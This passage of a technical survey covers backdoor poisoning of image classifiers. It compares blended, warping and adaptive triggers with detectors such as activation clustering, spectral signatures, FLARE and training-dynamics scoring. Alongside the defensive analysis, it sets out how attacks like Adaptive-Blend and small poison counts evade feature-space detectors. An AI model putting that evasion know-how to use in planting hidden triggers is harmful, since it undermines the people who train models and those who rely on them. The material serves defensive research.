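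*BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports higher success with a smaller rotation. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a 16-degree rotation worked on 99.7% of CIFAR-10 test pictures and a six-pixel translation on 99.66%, compared with 84.4% for the blended attack. The poisoning rate understates what the attacker has to do, because the attack also rotates or shifts all the remaining training pictures by smaller random amounts to teach the network the exact angle or distance. An attacker who can only upload pictures to the web couldn't do this.

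They tested no detector that inspects training data, and they don't say how they filled the areas the change uncovers. Moving a 32-pixel-wide picture six pixels to the right leaves 19% of the frame empty, and the clean pictures moved by at most three pixels. If the program filled the gap with black, every poison would have three black columns that the clean pictures lack, which would make the poisons an ideal target for a low-variance test.

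### What the change costs the attacker

Subtler transformations tend to make weaker backdoors. WaNet's attack success falls when the warp is very small, and *BppAttack* becomes less effective when it keeps seven of the eight bits per channel. In *BATT*, very small rotations and shifts reduced both attack success and accuracy on clean pictures. Nguyen and Tran attribute the weaker backdoor to the network treating nearly unchanged pictures with the wrong label as labelling mistakes. Xu and colleagues similarly describe such poisons as outliers.

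An attack may also succeed less often when the attacker doesn't control training. In *BATT*'s comparison, where the attacker changes only the data, WaNet succeeded on 67.66% of traffic signs, whereas Nguyen and Tran reported 98.78%. *BATT* also used a lower poisoning rate, 5% instead of 10%, so the difference may not be due to control over training alone.

Training that includes random rotations can protect the model, but only within the range it covers. When Wu and colleagues rotated the training signs by up to 45 degrees in either direction, triggers of 15, 30 and 45 degrees succeeded less than 1% of the time. A 90-degree trigger still worked on 74% of signs from many classes and 94% of stop signs. The 30-degree trigger also left the model vulnerable, but at 65–80 degrees instead of 25–45 degrees. Attacks in the new range succeeded up to about 60% of the time.

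The closest measurements of colour or geometry changes applied on top of a blended trigger come from pictures shown to an already trained model. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports that a blended trigger worked on 100% of test pictures under every tested change of hue, contrast or saturation, even when the strongest hue shifts reduced clean accuracy to 86.9%. Changes of position can disrupt a trigger more than colour changes do. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) proposes flipping or resizing each incoming picture as a defence, which requires no clean data and no access to the model's internals.

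No experiment appears to have measured whether colour changes or small shifts weaken a chain of blended images. Carlini found that large amounts of added noise weakened the chain, but these changes may weaken it less. Standard training already uses randomly shifted copies of images, so the guessed label could still pass from one image to the next in a shifted chain.

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, argue that adding more poisons makes a backdoor harder to remove from the model but easier to detect, while adding fewer does the opposite. By "detection" they mean recognising a backdoored model, not finding the poisoned images. Their defences repaired models attacked in six ways, including WaNet, with at most a two-point loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 this took trusted data equal to 1% of the training set. The experiments vary the number of poisons but not the strength of a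 colour or geometric change, so they don't show that a transformed blend is weaker than an ordinary one. Lukas and Kerschbaum also found that attackers who can alter the model's parameters make backdoors that are harder both to remove and to detect, which is another reason not to assume that results from attacker-controlled training apply to scraped data.

Changing a trigger's colour can help the attacker. *Color Matters* (2026) tested masks and sunglasses as triggers on faces in attacks on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model. When the attacker wanted black hair classified as blond, changing the mask from black to white raised the success rate from 84.7% to 91.7%. When the attacker wanted blond hair classified as black, the black mask worked better, with a success rate of 99.9% against 91.3% for the white one. The better colour was consistently the one closer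 to the target class. Abad and colleagues had earlier found that colour can matter a great deal, but that its effect depends on the dataset and the model, so the best colour is hard to choose in advance.

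## What a trained model adds to the pixel evidence

Pixel tests measure how much images differ, whether or not the differences matter to a classifier. Shifting an image by one pixel can produce a large difference and adding a faint watermark almost none, although only the watermark may carry a backdoor. A network trained on the suspect data learns to weight these differences by how well they predict the labels, so a trigger that is nearly invisible in pixel space can stand out in feature space.

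### How training magnifies a faint trigger

Blending the fine checkerboard from the discussion of principal components into 500 images in a class of 5,500 at α = 0.02 adds roughly 0.36 times the average pixel variance along the checkerboard's direction. If photographs already have 0.7 times the average variance in that direction, as in the 200th component, nobody looking through 3,072 components would notice the addition.

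When each image is scored along the checkerboard direction alone, the trigger moves a poisoned image's score by about 133 grey levels. Clean images' scores have a standard deviation of about 54, so the average poisoned image sits 2.5 standard deviations from the average clean one. This evidence is in the pixels, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no way to choose that direction from thousands of others.

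A trained model also learns from the labels. Most images with a high checkerboard score carry the target label, whatever they show, so giving weight to the checkerboard direction reduces the training loss. A network unit that stays at zero until the score is two standard deviations above average would respond to about 69% of the poisons and 2% of the clean images. Later layers can combine many such units and amplify the result.

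Training may also amplify the trigger's signal. When a poisoned frog image is relabelled "lorry", its frog features all push the network towards "frog", and the trigger has to outweigh them to produce "lorry". Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, give this as one of two explanations for why poisons separate from clean images in feature space. The other is that the network learns two nearly unrelated tasks, recognising objects and recognising the trigger, and nothing in training requires it to represent them in the same way. Both explanations are intuitions rather than proofs, but they guided the design of an attack that reduces the separation.

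### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, whose raw-pixel clustering did poorly on MNIST digits, designed that test as a baseline for clustering a network's activations. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Pass every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer as one list of numbers.
3. Within each class, reduce these lists to a few dimensions with independent component analysis and split them into two clusters with k-means.
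4. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

Because k-means always returns two clusters, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues propose three ways to take the last decision. The cheapest compares sizes. In their experiments clean classes split into roughly equal halves, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious. Another uses the silhouette score, which compares an image's average distance a to its own cluster with its average distance b to the other one:

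silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A class average near 0 means the two clusters overlap, and an average near 1 means they are compact and far apart. The suggested threshold for calling a class poisoned is between 0.10 and 0.15.

The check that needs the most compute retrains the network without the suspect cluster and then classifies the removed images. If the retrained network gives 20 of 500 images their dataset label and classifies 470 as frogs, the ratio is 20/470, far below the default threshold of 1, and the cluster is probably made of relabelled frogs. A clean-label attack would pass this check because its images are correctly labelled.

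In early experiments on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, k-means put poisoned and legitimate examples in different clusters more than 99% of the time. The triggers were small patches of inverted pixels, a sticky note and a signature at the end of a review, so none of these experiments tested blended triggers.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also average the original images in each cluster for a person to inspect. This would help with blends, because the shift in the mean is faint across a whole class but easy to see once clustering isolates the poisoned images.

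### Spectral signatures

The spectral-signature method applies principal components to activations instead of pixels. For each class, the defender subtracts the mean activation ā from every image's activations a, finds the direction v in which the results vary most, and computes

score = ((a − ā) · v)²

The images with the highest scores are the suspects. If v points from the clean images to the poisons and the gap between their averages is Δ, the class mean lies a fraction q of the way across that gap, where q is the within-class share. Ignoring the ordinary spread within each group, the scores are

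poisoned image: (1 − q)² · Δ²

clean image: q² · Δ²

When poisoned images make up 10% of a class (q = 10%), each scores 81 times as high as a clean image. At 50% the scores are equal, however large the gap between the two groups. Above 50% the clean images become the outliers, which fits the unexpectedly high scores clean images received when Li and colleagues tested their sample-specific triggers. The method therefore works only when poisoned images are a minority of their class, even if the network separates the two groups perfectly.

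### A test of both methods in 2026

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, September 2026) combines the two detectors. Tamang converts each spectral score to a percentile rank within its class and averages that rank with a clustering flag, which is 1 for images in the smaller cluster and 0 otherwise. If the smaller cluster holds more than 35% of a class's images, the flag is 0 for the whole class.

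He tested the combination on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, with 1%, 5% and 10% of the training images poisoned and five training runs per setting. The trigger was an opaque 3-by-3-pixel white square rather than a blended pattern, so the results show how the detectors behave at different poisoning rates but not how well they find blends.

The "ceiling" in this table is the AUROC a spectral detector would have if it ranked every poisoned image above every clean image in the target class. It is calculated from the class sizes and is not one of Tamang's figures.

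| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Within-class share | Spectral AUROC | Ceiling | Clustering recall | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0.0% | 0.545 |

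The ceiling is below 1 because percentile ranks spread every class evenly from 0 to 1, so the top images of a clean class rank as high as the poisons. On X-rays, the spectral detector nearly reached this ceiling. Its apparent decline from 0.986 to 0.894 comes from the ranking, so we can infer almost nothing about the features from it.

On CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, the clustering flagged nothing in any run and the spectral scores were close to chance, even though the backdoor worked on 97.2% of test images. Tamang suggests that the 35% limit suppressed the clustering flag, since poison made up half of the target class, but he could not confirm how k-means had divided the class. He does not explain the spectral failure, but an explanation follows from the formula above, because poisoned and clean images lie equally far from the class mean when each makes up half of the class.

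The false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 are more worrying for everyday use. Clustering flagged about 3% of the images in two of the five runs and none in the others, although only the random seed differed. It never flagged an image in the unpoisoned X-ray data. Requiring both detectors to agree might prevent such false alarms, but in the one X-ray run for which Tamang gives details, it cut recall from 100% to 61.7% without improving precision, which was already perfect. Recall had to fall because the rule flags images only from the top tenth of each class, and 16% of the target class was poisoned.

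### Blends that stay close to clean images

Qi and colleagues measured how far poisons separate from clean target-class images in CIFAR-10, using the silhouette score of a trained network's features. Of six existing attacks, plain blending separated least:

| Attack | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| BadNets (visible patch) | 0.47 |
| Input-aware triggers | 0.44 |
| Clean-label attack | 0.40 |
| ISSBA (hidden text) | 0.39 |
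| TaCT (works only on chosen source classes) | 0.29 |
| Plain blend | 0.26 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.11 |

The order is surprising because researchers designed several of these attacks to be subtler than a translucent cartoon. ISSBA's noise is hard to see and differs from image to image, but the network produces a stronger common signal from it than from the blended cartoon.

Qi and colleagues based Adaptive-Blend, the last row of the table, on blending. The attacker cuts the trigger into 16 pieces and blends a random half of them into each image at α = 0.15. Half of these images get the target label, and the other half keep their correct labels. At test time, the attacker uses the whole trigger at α = 0.2.

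If the network relied on the trigger alone, it would misclassify the correctly labelled images that carry it. To fit all the labels, it has to use the trigger together with the rest of the picture, so the features of the poisoned images stay closer to those of ordinary images. This also weakens the backdoor. The stronger trigger at test time makes up for some of the loss, a technique that goes back to the original blending experiments.

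Four detectors that look for separation in feature space gave these results, averaged over three runs with 150 relabelled poisons. SPECTRE is a stronger version of spectral signatures that first estimates the features' normal variation in a way that a few outliers can't distort.

| Detector | Plain blend: poisons found | Attack success after retraining | Adaptive-Blend: poisons found | Attack success after retraining |
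|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.0% | – | 76.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% | 58.6% | 13.3% | 62.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0.0% | 87.8% | 0.0% | 76.0% |
| SCAn | 0.0% | 87.8% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 5.7% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Only SPECTRE's results show the full effect of the new attack, because activation clustering and SCAn had already missed every plain blend. SCAn did find nearly all the blends in Yang and colleagues' test with 500 poisons. With 150, the poisons make up only about 3% of the target class, so separating them barely improves a two-way split. A small number of poisons can therefore evade some feature-space detectors without any special design.

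SPECTRE still found 84% of the poisons when Qi and colleagues used only 50 plain blends. It found 67.3% of the poisons that carried partial triggers, and none when they added 450 correctly labelled images, but the backdoor then worked only 56.5% of the time. The attack also loses much of its stealth when the number of relabelled poisons grows to 1,000, because the network learns a strong trigger signal despite the penalty.

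Adaptive-Blend also leaves less evidence in the pixels. At the white pixel used in earlier examples, half of the poisons receive the trigger at α = 0.15, so the poisons' mean rises by about 10 levels instead of 27 and their variance falls by about 11% instead of 36%. Even if the defender had isolated all 150 poisons, the standard errors would be about 5 levels for the mean and 12% for the variance.

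Adaptive-Blend disproves the assumption that poisoned images always form an obvious cluster in the final layer, but some separation remains. When Qi and colleagues trained a linear classifier with the poisoned images labelled, it still found a difference between their features and those of clean images, though a much smaller one than for plain blends.

### Using every layer

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues found that using the last hidden layer alone worked better on MNIST than adding earlier ones. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested more kinds of attack and reached the opposite conclusion. When each class's poisoned images were given the next class's label, patch triggers were visible in the early and middle layers but faded in the deeper ones.

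FLARE therefore collects evidence from every layer of the network. Each layer produces feature maps, which are grids of activations that record how strongly a pattern appears at each position. FLARE uses the average and spread that the network has stored for each map to judge how unusual each activation is, and keeps only the most unusual one from each map. An image's list contains one value for every map.

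A second program compresses the lists to a few dimensions, and HDBSCAN, a variant of DBSCAN that works at all densities at once, divides the whole dataset into two groups. The method measures how long each group holds together as the required density increases:

stability = density at which the group breaks up − density at which it first appears

Because poisoned images share a trigger, they should form a tight, stable group. Clean images of different classes can also form tight groups, especially in deep layers, so FLARE removes the last layers one at a time until the clean images form a single group. It then flags the more stable of the two groups as poisoned.

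These are the results for blended triggers at a poisoning rate of 10%, as recall and false positive rate:

| Dataset and labels | Activation clustering | FLARE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one target class | 0.0% / 6.1% | 100.0% / 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, next class's label | 0.0% / 10.0% | 99.6% / 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 0.0% / 10.0% | 99.4% / 0.03% |
| Tiny ImageNet, one target class | 46.5% / 0.0% | 99.97% / 0.0% |
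| Tiny ImageNet, next class's label | 0.0% / 0.5% | 99.6% / 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, random labels | 0.5% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% |

When every poisoned CIFAR-10 image carried the same target label, four detectors besides FLARE also found at least 98.5% of the poisoned images, but they flagged between 4% and 26% of the clean ones. When each poisoned image instead carried the label of the class after its own, those four found at most 15%. After Hou and colleagues removed the images FLARE flagged from the single-target dataset and retrained, the blended attack succeeded 0.19% of the time, and accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 93.7% for the poisoned model.

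FLARE flagged 0.01% of unpoisoned CIFAR-10, about five images, but 2.89% of unpoisoned Tiny ImageNet, about 2,900. These results are less uniform than Hou and colleagues suggest when they describe them as close to zero. As described, the procedure always labels one of its two groups as poison, so a defender would need to inspect the flagged images before concluding that an attack took place.

It is unknown whether FLARE can detect Adaptive-Blend. Hou and colleagues tested it on a related attack, Adaptive-Patch, which uses several faint patches, and it found 92.1% of the poisoned images with 1.05% false positives. But they poisoned 10% of the dataset, or 5,000 images, and Qi and colleagues had already shown that these attacks become conspicuous at 1,000. Hou and colleagues also tested FLARE at poisoning rates down to 2%, but against five other attacks, none of them a blending attack. A test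 with 150 Adaptive-Blend images would be much more informative.

### Watching a label spread

A network also learns some images sooner than others. Some defences, including the ABL method compared earlier, look for images learned unusually fast. Hou and colleagues confirmed that single-target backdoors form within the first few epochs, but found that backdoors that are spread over all classes develop more slowly than ordinary accuracy. Telltale, which they describe as a concurrent method, instead records each image's loss throughout training and clusters the resulting curves.

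For chains of blends, the timing is more revealing still. The attack works because each mixture passes its guessed label to the next, so the network's predictions should change along the chain one image after another. Carlini turned this into a detector. After every epoch he records the network's predicted probabilities for each unlabelled image, written fₖ(u) for image u at epoch k, and computes the change

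Δₖ(u) = fₖ₊₁(u) − fₖ(u)

He then compares the changes in image u with those in image v one epoch later:

influence of u on v = Σₖ |Δₖ(u) − Δₖ₊₁(v)|² + a similar term for their final predictions

A low value means a strong influence, despite the name. Suppose there are two classes, and the network's probability for the target class jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 for image u. The sum is 0 if the probability for image v makes the same jump one epoch later, and 2.56 if it does so ten epochs later. An image's final score is the average of its five lowest values with other images, and Carlini reports that using any number from two to ten works about as well.

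In a FixMatch run with 0.2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, clean images scored about 2 × 10⁻² on average. Every poisoned image scored below 2 × 10⁻⁴, and their average was 3 × 10⁻⁵. The poisoned images depended almost entirely on one another, while clean images typically depend on many others at once. Carlini reports perfect separation of poisoned and clean images on every task he considered when the attack succeeded.

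When the attack failed, the detector still found all the poisons, but the false positive rate rose to 0.1%. That is about 50 false alarms in 50,000 images, so if the chain had 100 poisons, about a third of the flagged images would be clean. Carlini found no statistically significant loss of accuracy from deleting the flagged images.

The score does not use pixel values. Brightening each poison by a different amount or shifting it sideways can break up a cluster in pixel space, but if the label still spreads along the chain during training, the predictions still change in sequence. An attacker who prevented this sequence might also prevent the attack from working. The same reasoning applies to chains made by an image generator, but it is an inference from the score's definition, not a measurement on jittered or generated chains. Carlini himself calls the measure simplistic and expects future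 attacks to defeat it.

The detector has no obvious use against a fixed-trigger blend in labelled data, because each poisoned image already has its label and doesn't need to get it from a neighbouring image.

### Pixels, features and weights compared

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten backdoor attacks on four datasets and compared the size of the traces each attack left in the images, in the network's features and in its parameters. Attacks with small traces in one of the three often had large traces in another, and no attack had the smallest traces in all three.

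These are some of their results for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network. The pixel change is calculated from their mean squared errors and refers to the training images. The channel response measures how strongly the trigger changes the activations in the last convolutional layer.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Typical pixel change (grey levels) | Silhouette score | Channel response | Attack success |
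|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 5% | 23 | 0.47 | 3.1 | 99.8% |
| | 0.3% | 23 | 0.28 | 4.3 | 94.8% |
| WaNet | 5% | 7 | 0.38 | 10.7 | 98.5% |
| BppAttack | 5% | 2 | 0.50 | 8.5 | 99.8% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 5% | 12 | 0.23 | 2.1 | 53.9% |
| | 0.3% | 12 | 0.15 | 4.6 | 87.9% |

BppAttack changes pixels by about a tenth as much as plain blending does, yet its poisons separate slightly more in feature space and cause almost three times the channel response. WaNet's slight warp causes an even larger response. This fits the argument that a network has to amplify a smaller change more to reach the same decision. Overall, pixel, feature and parameter measures hardly agree. Within a dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.09 between pixel and feature measures and −0.28 between pixel and parameter measures. Feature and parameter measures agreed somewhat better, at 0.42.

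The table also qualifies Qi and colleagues' ranking. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the rate closest to theirs, the plain blend again separated less than BadNets, which scored 0.36. At 5%, it separated more than WaNet. Blending therefore seems to help an attack in feature space mainly when the poisoning rate is low.

Adaptive-Blend's low score at 5% is misleading because the backdoor worked only about half the time, and a network that has barely learned the trigger shows little trace of it in its features. The 0.3% row is a fairer test, and its silhouette score is about half that of a plain blend. But the adaptive design showed no advantage on another feature measure, which compares the two distributions along the directions that best distinguish them. Adaptive-Blend scored 2.10 and the plain blend 2.08.

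Tajalli and colleagues also analysed ten defences. Each tended to depend on the kind of trace it was built to find, so an attack that evades one detector may still leave evidence that another can detect.

### The price of training on suspect data

Training a network takes much longer than most pixel tests. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 1,365 seconds, and FLARE's extraction and clustering took another 180. They count only the 180 seconds as extra time, since they say the developer had to train a model anyway. But that model contains the backdoor, and retraining from scratch on the cleaned data brings the total to about 2,900 seconds, roughly twice the normal training time. Carlini likewise reports that his defence doubles training time. The added time is trivial for a small benchmark, but it may determine whether anyone runs the check on a model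 that takes weeks to train.

Repairing the first model takes less computation than fully retraining it. Hou and colleagues train it to stop assigning the flagged images to the attacker's class while continuing to train it on the remaining data. This reduced the blended attack's success rate to 0.36%, but accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 93.4% after full retraining.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures also need labels, which the defender doesn't yet have in the images-only setting. Carlini's detector avoids this problem because semi-supervised learning predicts the labels during training, though it needs a few labelled images to start.

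The backdoor may also fail to form in the network used for screening. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests, WaNet worked on 98.5% of images in a ResNet-18 but only 22.1% in a small vision transformer, a different type of network. For BppAttack the figures were 99.8% and 3.5%, while the plain blend stayed at 99.0%. A defender who screened the data with a transformer could find nothing in its features and then train a ResNet that learned the backdoor. Granziol and Flynn's experiments showed that even a change in learning rate can decide whether a backdoor forms. Screening with the same architecture and settings as the final model reduces this risk but rules out using a smaller network to save compute. Of the methods here, only Carlini's has been shown to find the poisons after the attack itself had failed.
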